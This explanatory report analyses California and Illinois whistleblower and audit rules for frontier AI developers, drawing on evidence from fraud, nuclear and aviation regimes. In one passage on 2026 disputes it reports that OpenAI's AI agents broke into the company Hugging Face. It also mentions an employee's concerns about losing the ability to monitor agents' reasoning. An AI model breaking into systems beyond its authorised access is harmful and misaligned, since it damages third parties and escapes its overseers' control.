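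The newsletter Out of Control predicted that employees would use whistleblower claims under these rules as a "layoff shield". The text gives some basis for that worry, because the threshold is low and an order can last until a court or agency decides the case. But an injunction cannot stop a developer from disciplining or dismissing the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. In a genuine mass layoff, a developer that selected people by documented criteria should be able to use that exception, though it might have to argue for it in court first.

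Section 1107.1 lets the court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins but does not mention damages. Greenberg Traurig reads it as allowing them, and the provisions on civil actions and fees would have much less purpose without them. An employee who reported a breach of law can also sue under the general whistleblower law, for which Kruger confirms a private right to damages. SB 53 makes the remedies cumulative, so the employee can bring both claims.

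The Institute puts the state penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The penalty is part of section 1102.5, the general law, so it may not apply when a covered employee reports a danger that broke no law. Damages, legal costs and publicity are more likely to deter a developer, but none of these helps if the company punishes someone else instead. The Institute points out that the law does not protect the employee's relatives, although both members of a couple often work in the AI industry in the San Francisco Bay Area.

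Greenberg Traurig advises employers to review every adverse action against a covered employee before taking it. During that review, a developer should write down its reasons and check how it treated other people who did the same thing, because its case at the second step will depend on this evidence.

### Illinois: a prohibition with its remedy in another statute

Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation, notice duty and internal channel into section 20 of its Act, but left out the two-step test, the injunction rules and the attorney's fees. Section 25, on penalties, does not list retaliation among the violations and provides that nothing in the Act creates a private right of action. Someone who read only this Act would conclude that a developer could ignore section 20 without legal consequences.

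The remedy is in the state's general Whistleblower Act, which section 20 expressly preserves. SB 315 also amended that Act to make it unlawful for an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new law. The new law's denial of a private right of action seems unlikely to block such a claim, because the employee would be suing under a different statute that has its own right to sue, and section 30 of the new law preserves existing remedies. A developer might still argue otherwise.

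The current remedies come largely from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which strengthened the Whistleblower Act from January 2025. An employee who wins can get:

- an injunction, and reinstatement with the same seniority;
- back pay with 9 percent interest, and front pay (compensation for future lost earnings);
- up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, a sum that does not depend on proof of a particular loss;
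- litigation costs, including expert witnesses and reasonable attorney's fees;
- a further $10,000 civil penalty, which the court must award and the employer pays to the employee.

The Illinois attorney general can also investigate retaliation, issue subpoenas and sue for the same relief on the employee's behalf, with an extra penalty of up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years. These sums are far below the $1 million or $3 million available for a missing audit.

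The Illinois General Assembly's codified *Whistleblower Act* defines retaliation broadly to include threats, interference with a former employee's new job, and any action outside work that would dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. The employer has a defense if it acted "solely upon grounds other than" the employee's use of protected rights. This wording is stricter on employers than California's second step, which lets a developer win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, even if the report played a part. In Illinois, the defense seems to fail if the report played any part. But the Illinois Act does not set a "clear and convincing" standard or describe the employee's burden as carefully as California does, so courts have more room to make the employee's task harder.

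Two further details favor Illinois employees. The Whistleblower Act requires only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than the "reasonable cause" in section 20. The clause that SB 315 added also doesn't specify who must receive a report, whereas the Act's main clauses refer to public bodies, government agencies and supervisors. An employee could argue that the clause protects even reporting a violation to a newspaper, although these laws generally don't cover going public. No court has ruled on this argument, so relying on it would be risky.

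Employees can sue over retaliation, but not over a developer's failure to set up the internal channel or send the monthly updates that section 20 requires. The attorney general might try to treat a missing notice to employees as a missing "document" under section 25, but a missing channel does not fit any item listed there. In California, a covered employee could at least ask a court to order the developer to comply.

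A summary in the National Law Review wrongly dates the whistleblower protections to January 1, 2028. Section 99 brings the whole Act into force a year earlier, and section 20 does not include the delay that the General Assembly wrote into the framework and audit duties. A developer that relied on the summary would go a year without the internal channel the law requires.

### One invented case, from report to judgment

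This example again uses the promised biological-weapons test that never happened, this time at a large frontier developer in California. All dates below are in 2027.

| Date | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer releases a model, and its transparency report claims that the test took place. | If it did not, the developer broke its framework and published a false statement. |
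| March 8 | A safety researcher finds no test results. A colleague on the testing team tells her there was no time. She writes this down. | She now has reasonable cause for her belief. |
| March 10 | She uses the anonymous channel and accuses the research director, who is a company officer. | The developer must send her monthly updates. |
| March 31 | The developer shares her report with its other officers and its directors. | It has met the quarterly duty. |
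| April 9 | The first update tells her that the company is reviewing the matter. | This probably satisfies the statute. |
| May 3 | She writes to the attorney general under her own name and tells her manager that she has done so. | The law protects both disclosures, and the developer now knows who made them. |
| June 7 | The developer dismisses her, citing two deadlines she missed in January. | The developer has given a reason that may be genuine. |
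| June 14 | She sues and asks for an injunction. | She needs to show reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. |
| July 2 | The judge orders the developer to keep employing her until the case ends. | An appeal will not suspend the order. |

At trial, she has to prove that her report contributed to the dismissal. Her evidence is the timing of the dismissal, five weeks after she told her manager, and perhaps a message in which the manager complains about her letter. She does not have to deny that she missed the deadlines.

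The developer must then show that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone. If a memo from February, before any report, records a decision to dismiss her in June, the developer should win. If three colleagues missed similar deadlines and kept their jobs, it will probably lose. If the evidence is mixed, the higher standard favors her.

In Illinois, the same researcher would have to base her 2027 report on the false statement rather than the breach of the framework. If her salary was $300,000 and she spent a year out of work, back pay would come to about $300,000 before interest, and the liquidated damages and penalty could add at most $20,000. A researcher who quickly found another well-paid job could therefore claim much less.

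### Disputes at AI companies in 2026

Several former employees of AI companies claimed in 2026 that their employers had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Each case depends at least partly on why the company acted, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, according to Landymore in Futurism, who relied on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The company added that she had made valuable contributions, Thubron reported in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode"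 fired over sex discrimination claim* (2026).

In the opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use her case to argue that the law fails insiders. They write that her dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety, and conclude that almost no one can prove that it was retaliation.

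This is too pessimistic about the test in California, where someone whose report the law protects doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason is false. Beiermeister would have more difficulty showing that the law protects her report. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, however serious the danger to children, so she would instead need to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed to be a breach of law. If she could, and if her objections contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway. Neither point is clear from the public accounts.

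In June 2026 a former engineer sued xAI in a California state court. He claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The court has not yet tested his allegations. He may have a stronger case over the bias concerns, because discrimination often breaks existing law, while a general safety concern may not.

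The dispute closest to the subject of these laws began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an attack that July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, describes their claim that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

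OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators. dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that Korbak had repeatedly raised concerns internally about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

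Under California law, whom each of them told matters a great deal. Section 1107.1 does not list outside safety organizations such as METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni only for talking to such groups, he might have no claim under that section, even if everything he told them was true and harmless. Korbak's internal warnings seem to support a stronger claim, provided that he was a covered employee, raised them with someone the statute lists, and had reasonable cause to connect them to a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

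A confidentiality investigation is also a plausible independent reason for a dismissal, unlike a vague complaint about performance. To rely on it, OpenAI would have to produce the policy, evidence of the breach, and probably some sign that it also dismisses people who commit similar breaches but haven't raised safety concerns. Balesni publicly invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not. If the researchers sued and proved the first step, OpenAI could no longer decline to specify its concerns. The researchers also warned in their letter that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. A California court would have to consider that effect if one of the researchers was a covered employee and asked for an injunction.

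## What whistleblower laws have achieved in other industries

The AI statutes are too new to have a track record. Congress has protected whistleblowers in nuclear power, aviation and finance for much longer, and researchers have studied who reports wrongdoing, what happens to them and whether money changes their behavior. Employees are a good source of information, but the evidence that protection from retaliation leads them to report is much weaker.

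### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and left out suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had set the exposure in motion. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

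In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's board or management exposed the fraud. Employees did so most often, in 17 percent of these cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each. Auditors exposed only about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, 7 percent.

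Dyck and colleagues explain this largely by the effort needed to get information. Employees come across evidence during their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. This should apply even more strongly to AI developers, because they publish nothing about their safety work as detailed as the company accounts short sellers can study.

Their figures for the press are less encouraging for the AI laws, which do not protect an employee who goes to a journalist. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the share that journalists exposed rose to 24 percent.

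The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and problems that companies fixed quietly. A fraud that an employee secretly revealed to a reporter would also be counted as one the press uncovered, so the true share uncovered by employees may be higher.

Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties because they spoke up. Many told reporters they would not speak up again.

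### What protection from retaliation achieves by itself

Congress tried to reduce that cost with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. The act uses nearly the same two-step test as California's AI law. Employees first file a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. The losing side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges.

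*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower decision from roughly the law's first three years, more than 700 in total. OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6 percent), and the Labor Department's judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5 percent). According to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*, the department's review board, which hears final appeals, had by then never ruled for a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower and had overturned three of the judges' six decisions in favor of employees.

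Most employees lost on legal grounds before anyone examined why the employer had acted against them. OSHA rejected about two thirds of cases this way, and the judges rejected 95 percent. Many had missed a 90-day filing deadline, which accounts for a third of the losses before judges. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a public company, or had reported fraud in general without connecting it to securities.

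In the few cases that reached the question of why the employee was dismissed, employees won 10.7 percent at OSHA and 55.6 percent before the judges. Moberly concludes that OSHA was misapplying a test that favors employees, and suggests that the agency's regulations and tight budget contributed. The judges' percentage seems to rest on only about nine cases, so it is weak evidence of how often employees win when the test is applied properly.

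California's AI law has the same weakness, because its generous test helps only whistleblowers whose reports fit the law's narrow definitions. But whistleblowers in California can go directly to court, without first going through an agency that has too few investigators.

Another possible explanation for the low success rate is that the complaints were weak. Employers' lawyers suggested this to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), which counted 25 claims upheld and 1,066 dismissed by the middle of that year. They may be partly right, but a dismissal by OSHA was poor evidence of whether a complaint had merit. The Labor Department's inspector general looked at a year of whistleblower investigations under three statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley. About 80 percent did not meet one or more of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower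 program*.

Congress removed two of the obstacles in 2010, when it extended the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days and made clear that the Act covered subsidiaries. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of a public company's contractors. OSHA's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest on its statistics page, show no sign that employees began to win more often, which suggests that these legal barriers were not the main problem. The table totals the six years and includes the equivalent laws for nuclear power and aviation.

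| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Nuclear | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld by OSHA | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Settled | 156 | 43 | 81 |
| Dismissed | 466 | 91 | 330 |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 17 | 60 |
| Moved to federal court | 89 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 803 | 159 | 484 |

OSHA upheld 9 of the 475 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that were not settled or withdrawn, or 1.9 percent. Moberly, who also left out settlements and withdrawals, found a rate about twice as high and called it surprisingly low. The results look less bleak with settlements included, since nearly one employee in five got one. However, the figures do not show how much those employees received, and a company may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs.

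The number of new Sarbanes-Oxley complaints also fell. OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* records 235 in fiscal year 2008, and there were 106 in 2023. Some employees may have given up on the procedure, and others may have switched to a better one, because since 2010 an employee who reports to the SEC can sue over retaliation directly in federal court.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Sarbanes-Oxley encouraged employees to report fraud, which would have made the low success rates matter less. Employees exposed 18 percent of the frauds before the law and 13 percent afterwards. The comparison is crude because the later period was short, Congress changed many other rules at the same time, and the employees' share can fall simply because other groups expose more frauds. Still, their explanation is plausible. A law that protects someone's current job does nothing about hostile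 colleagues or blocked promotions, and it is useless if the company goes bankrupt after the exposure.

### Murray v. UBS and retaliatory intent

In February 2024 the US Supreme Court settled one dispute about the Sarbanes-Oxley test in favor of employees. The employee in the case, Trevor Murray, wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He claimed that two trading desk leaders pressed him to make the reports more favorable to the bank's business, and that he told his supervisor. The supervisor then recommended removing him or moving him to a post without the certification duty, and UBS fired him. Murray complained to the Labor Department, got no decision within 180 days, then sued in federal court and won nearly $1 million.

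A federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". Justice Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected that requirement. An employee does not have to show that the employer was angry about the report or wanted to punish anyone, so an employer that moves a whistleblower because it sincerely thinks he would be happier elsewhere can still break the law. The second step of the test already protects an employer that would have done the same thing without the report.

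In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one. This time the reason was that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority thought this let the jury find for Murray without deciding that his report had actually contributed to his firing.

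A court applying California's AI law does not have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute, but it would probably find the reasoning persuasive. A developer could therefore lose if it dismissed a researcher because his protected report had made colleagues uncomfortable working with him, even if nobody bore him ill will.

### Whether rewards bring more wrongdoing to light

Congress has also tried paying whistleblowers. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf when a company has defrauded it. The Justice Department can take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. If the company is found liable, it must pay three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers.

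These rewards are available mainly where the government is a large customer, and Dyck and colleagues used this to test their effect. In health care, where public programs pay many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues also checked whether employees in regulated industries might be more alert to wrongdoing, and whether health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what executives do, but neither explained the gap.

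It is still a comparison between industries, and ordinary staff may recognize medical billing fraud more easily than a false balance sheet. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) avoids this problem by looking only at the False Claims Act and using differences in how favorably federal appeals courts treated whistleblowers. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, longer Justice Department investigations, and a larger share of suits that ended with the government joining or the company settling.

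Whistleblowers also seem to help once a case is open. Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) found that enforcement actions over false financial statements brought higher penalties and longer prison sentences when a whistleblower was involved, and that regulators started proceedings sooner. But employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which could explain part of the difference. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's rewards, so the study is better evidence for the value of inside information than for paying for it.

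The False Claims Act figures for fiscal year 2025 are the highest ever. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of the total to whistleblower suits and counts 1,297 new ones, up from 980 the year before. The 2024 total was about $3.1 billion, according to Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the 2025 total includes judgments under appeal, among them one of $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, so not all of the money has been collected.

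Under the SEC's program, the whistleblower submits a tip instead of suing. If the tip leads to an action with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. The figures below come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Rewards paid out | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
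| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The amounts are erratic because a few huge cases dominate them; one person received $279 million in 2023. Rewards also come years after the tips that earned them, so the table cannot show how tips in a given year affected enforcement. A whistleblower gets nothing unless the regulator brings a case and collects, and the SEC now brings fewer than half as many cases as it did three years ago. Under the False Claims Act, three of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample waited five to ten years for rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

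### Worthless tips and bypassed hotlines

Companies often object that rewards attract people with nothing useful to report. Bad tips do waste staff time, but the regulator can limit the damage. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025 and rewarded 48 people, which seems to support the objection. However, two individuals sent about 12,000 of those tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC also turned down 275 people who claimed a reward and barred five from the program, a penalty it can impose for three or more frivolous claims.

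Dyck and colleagues answer the objection that rewards attract opportunists by showing that frivolous suits were no more common in health care than elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they counted frivolous shareholder lawsuits rather than frivolous tips from employees. Dey and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that the government joined a larger share of suits when rewards were larger, whereas that share should have fallen if larger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists.

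The problem could still get worse. Whistleblower lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, that artificial intelligence was causing a surge of tips, although they thought some might eventually produce good cases. A reward program for frontier AI could avoid much of this surge by accepting claims only from people who had worked for or with a developer, a far smaller group than the shareholders who might suspect fraud.

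The other common objection is that employees will hold out for a reward instead of reporting problems inside the company, where someone could have fixed them sooner. That would be a real loss. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed well over a million reports to the internal hotlines of American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The study can't prove that the hotlines caused the difference, since well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

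But there is little evidence that rewards stop employees from reporting internally. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed people who had brought successful False Claims Act cases against drug companies. Of 22 who had worked inside the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the matter internally. The interviews left out employees whose companies had acted on their concerns, because those employees had no reason to sue. The SEC also encourages employees to report internally first. It can increase a whistleblower's reward for using the company's reporting system and reduce it for interfering with that system. It made no reductions for interference in 2025.

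An AI developer should therefore welcome frequent use of its internal reporting channel. A board that receives no reports for several quarters has reason to ask whether staff trust the channel.

### Nuclear power: a regulator that can punish retaliation

Everything so far concerns fraud, where someone has broken the law and the loss can be measured in money. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI safety because an engineer may worry about an accident that has not happened and may never happen. Federal law protects employees of nuclear plants and their contractors who raise safety concerns. Its text mainly covers violations, but the safety rules are so extensive that a serious concern will nearly always relate to one of them.

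Employees bring their own claims to the Labor Department and rarely win there, as the table above shows. Moberly found that nuclear workers won only 4 of 140 cases in the early 2000s, an even lower rate than for Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a separate rule against retaliation, and it can fine a plant's operator or restrict its license whatever happens to the employee's own claim. By contrast, the million-dollar penalties in California's and Illinois's AI safety laws don't cover retaliation.

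The NRC used its powers most forcefully at Millstone, a Connecticut plant owned by Northeast Utilities. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the plant, objected that crews at one reactor were violating the plant's license by moving all of the reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool at once during refueling. He pressed the issue internally for about two years before going to the NRC, whose staff had known of the practice and tolerated it. Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. By then or soon afterwards, all three Millstone reactors had stopped running. The NRC ordered the company to hire an independent team to oversee how it treated employees who raised safety concerns, and required progress on this before the reactors could restart.

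That response was far stronger than anything in the AI statutes, under which a developer can keep operating throughout a dispute. But an expert regulator with inspectors at the plant already had most of the relevant information, and it did little until a magazine cover made the matter public.

### Aviation: reports without blame

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a hillside while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

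The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 it asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the program instead. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and it works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe. Nobody needs to have broken a rule.
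2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the person and return the part of the form with the name on it.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It adds many of the reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule by accident, it will not fine them or suspend their license, provided that they reported within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify.

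NASA has received more than two million reports in this way. Their number shows that people trust the system, but it does not prove that the system prevented accidents, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. The reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, since people choose whether to send one. The system does not help an employee whose employer is the problem, because it cannot investigate a company and its promise of leniency covers FAA penalties, not dismissal.

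### Boeing: warnings that nobody had to act on

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one such sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Congressional investigators later published the engineer's email.

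In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, wrote to the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers were making too many mistakes, and recommended stopping production until they caught up. He met the same executive in July, and wrote to the chief executive and the board after the first crash, but Boeing did not stop production. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on the software and its design, not on the factory conditions Pierson described, though his warnings are sometimes treated as predicting them. The engineer's email is the better example because it identified the actual fault almost three years before anyone died.

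Neither man needed more protection to speak. Both used ordinary channels and reached people who had the authority to act but decided not to. The AI laws would not have changed that decision. California's internal channel would bring a warning like Pierson's to the board sooner, but the board could still ignore it unless the developer's own framework required it to delay the model.

Boeing promised improvements after the crashes, including better ways for employees to raise concerns. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA found that employees still doubted whether the company would protect them from retaliation, and that the number of reporting channels confused them.

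### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Retaliation may do more damage in AI than in most industries because there are so few employers. Many of the fraud whistleblowers had to find work in another industry, and sometimes in another town. An accountant can change industries and still work as an accountant, but a researcher who specializes in the most capable models has only a handful of possible employers, which all watch one another. But AI researchers are in great demand, and universities, government institutes and outside evaluators may value someone who spoke up. Nobody has yet followed the careers of enough AI whistleblowers to know which effect is larger.

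Pay in shares or options can also discourage whistleblowing. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that those which gave the most were less likely to face whistleblower complaints. An employee with options loses money when misreporting is exposed. The same would be true of many AI researchers, especially those whose equity is worth millions. Dyck and colleagues looked for evidence that employees with large holdings instead act as watchdogs for their fellow shareholders, but did not find it.

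A reward could offset that loss only if it were large, and the penalties in the AI statutes are too small to fund one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed that amount, and its maximum share of 30 percent would come to $300,000. At the same rate, a later violation in New York or Illinois could in theory yield $900,000. None of the AI laws or pending federal bills offers a reward, and a legislature adding one would need higher penalties or another source of money. The multimillion-dollar payments behind the health-care results depend on triple damages for losses that can run to billions.

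Rewards of this kind also cannot cover dangers that break no law, because there is no penalty to share. Nearly all of the evidence in their favor concerns fraud, so it applies reasonably well to cases where a developer lied about a safety test, but hardly at all to cases where a researcher thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to release.

NASA's system suits that researcher better, since it accepts reports of hazards whether or not anyone broke a rule. Removing names is enough to conceal who wrote a published NASA report, because thousands of pilots fly the same approach to the same airport. But it would protect an AI researcher much less, because few people work on any one unreleased model. An AI version would probably have to keep most reports out of the public database and send them to a small technical staff, who could warn other developers in general terms.

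The nuclear example depends on a specialist regulator that can stop operations, and no American state has one for AI. An attorney general who receives a report about a frontier model must first find experts to assess it.

The False Claims Act's whistleblower reward might already cover some AI employees. The Justice Department uses the act against contractors that knowingly fail to meet cybersecurity requirements in their federal contracts. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency under a contract with safety requirements and lied about meeting them, an employee could try to sue on the same basis. The employee would have to show that the lie affected the government's decision to pay. The reward would depend on the government's loss rather than the danger to the public, so an employee who reported a very dangerous model might receive little if the contract was small.

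## Choosing an auditor: competence, independence and registration

Illinois requires large developers to have a yearly audit starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and no agency has to approve the choice. Whether the audit works as a check therefore depends partly on which firms the law lets a developer hire.

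### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly set four conditions in section 10(d) of its Act:

1. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
2. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
3. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
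4. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

The competence condition is easier to meet than it looks, because it concerns the firm's experience in hiring experts. The Act sets no minimum number of experts and does not require the firm to have audited an AI company before. An accounting firm that once brought in two specialists for a smaller project could claim to qualify.

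The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the other party clearly counts, but the audit fee clearly does not, because the Act allows it. Other relationships are harder to classify. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, so it earns money when OpenAI's product sells. An evaluator might receive free computing credits from a developer whose models it tests. A court could limit the term to ownership and loans or extend it to any substantial income. A cautious developer would assume the wider meaning.

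The ban also applies only to the two organizations, so the Act does not clearly forbid a member of the audit team from owning shares in the developer. The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it, so readers would at least learn about the shares.

The Act leaves out much of what people expect from an audit system. Auditors need no state license, and the same firm can audit a developer for twenty years. The Act does not expressly ban auditors from selling consulting services to the developer, although a court might treat substantial consulting income as a financial interest. No public body chooses the auditor or inspects its work, and the Act has no penalty for an auditor that does the job badly. American law already imposes several of these limits on firms that audit public companies' accounts.

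The attorney general has one indirect way to object to a poor choice of auditor. A developer faces a penalty if it fails to have an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)", and the attorney general could argue that an audit by an unqualified or conflicted firm does not meet that requirement. A developer should therefore keep a record of why it chose its auditor: the experts' qualifications, a signed statement of conflicts from each team member, and a contract with a fee that does not depend on the findings.

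### California's registry of auditors

California, by contrast, will regulate those who offer audits but does not require frontier developers to have one. An early version of SB 53 required a yearly audit. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several other bills with audit requirements, on subjects such as companion chatbots and AI in health care, and notes that none had yet become law with the requirement intact. It suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct an audit and by what standards. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that begin to supply such rules.

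The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This definition seems to exclude tests that only measure what a model can do. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the ban too broadly, as covering any AI audit.

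Registering is mostly paperwork. An auditor must give its contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, its certifications, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also submit a procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes all this with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 does not expressly let the agency reject an applicant for lack of skill, although the agency can write further regulations.

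The conduct rules are stricter than the entry rules, and in several respects stricter than Illinois's conduct rules. The table shows how both laws apply to relationships a developer might have with a prospective auditor.

| Relationship | Illinois, from 2028 | California's AB 1405, from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor owns a large stake in the developer | Barred | Barred |
| The fee rises if the report is favorable | Barred | Probably barred, as an interest that impairs independence |
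| The auditor also sells the developer consulting services | Unclear | Barred if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| The auditor designed the safeguards it would examine | Not expressly barred | Barred |
| A team member was in charge of those safeguards at the developer six months ago | Not expressly barred; the report must disclose the conflict | Barred until 12 months have passed |
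| A team member discusses a job with the developer during the audit | Not expressly barred; the report must disclose the conflict | Barred |
| A team member joins the developer soon after the audit | Allowed | Allowed, if they did not seek or negotiate the job during the audit |
| The same firm audits the developer every year for 20 years | Allowed | Allowed |

Where the Illinois column reads "not expressly barred", the attorney general could still argue that such an audit is not "independent", which the Act does not define. California's legislature also relaxed a rule in AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions a job until the report is finished.

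Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant or accounting firm must register, but satisfies the independence and reporting rules by following those of its own profession. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids imposing two sets of rules on accountants, who can already lose their licenses, but it gives the agency less control over the firms that may get much of the work.

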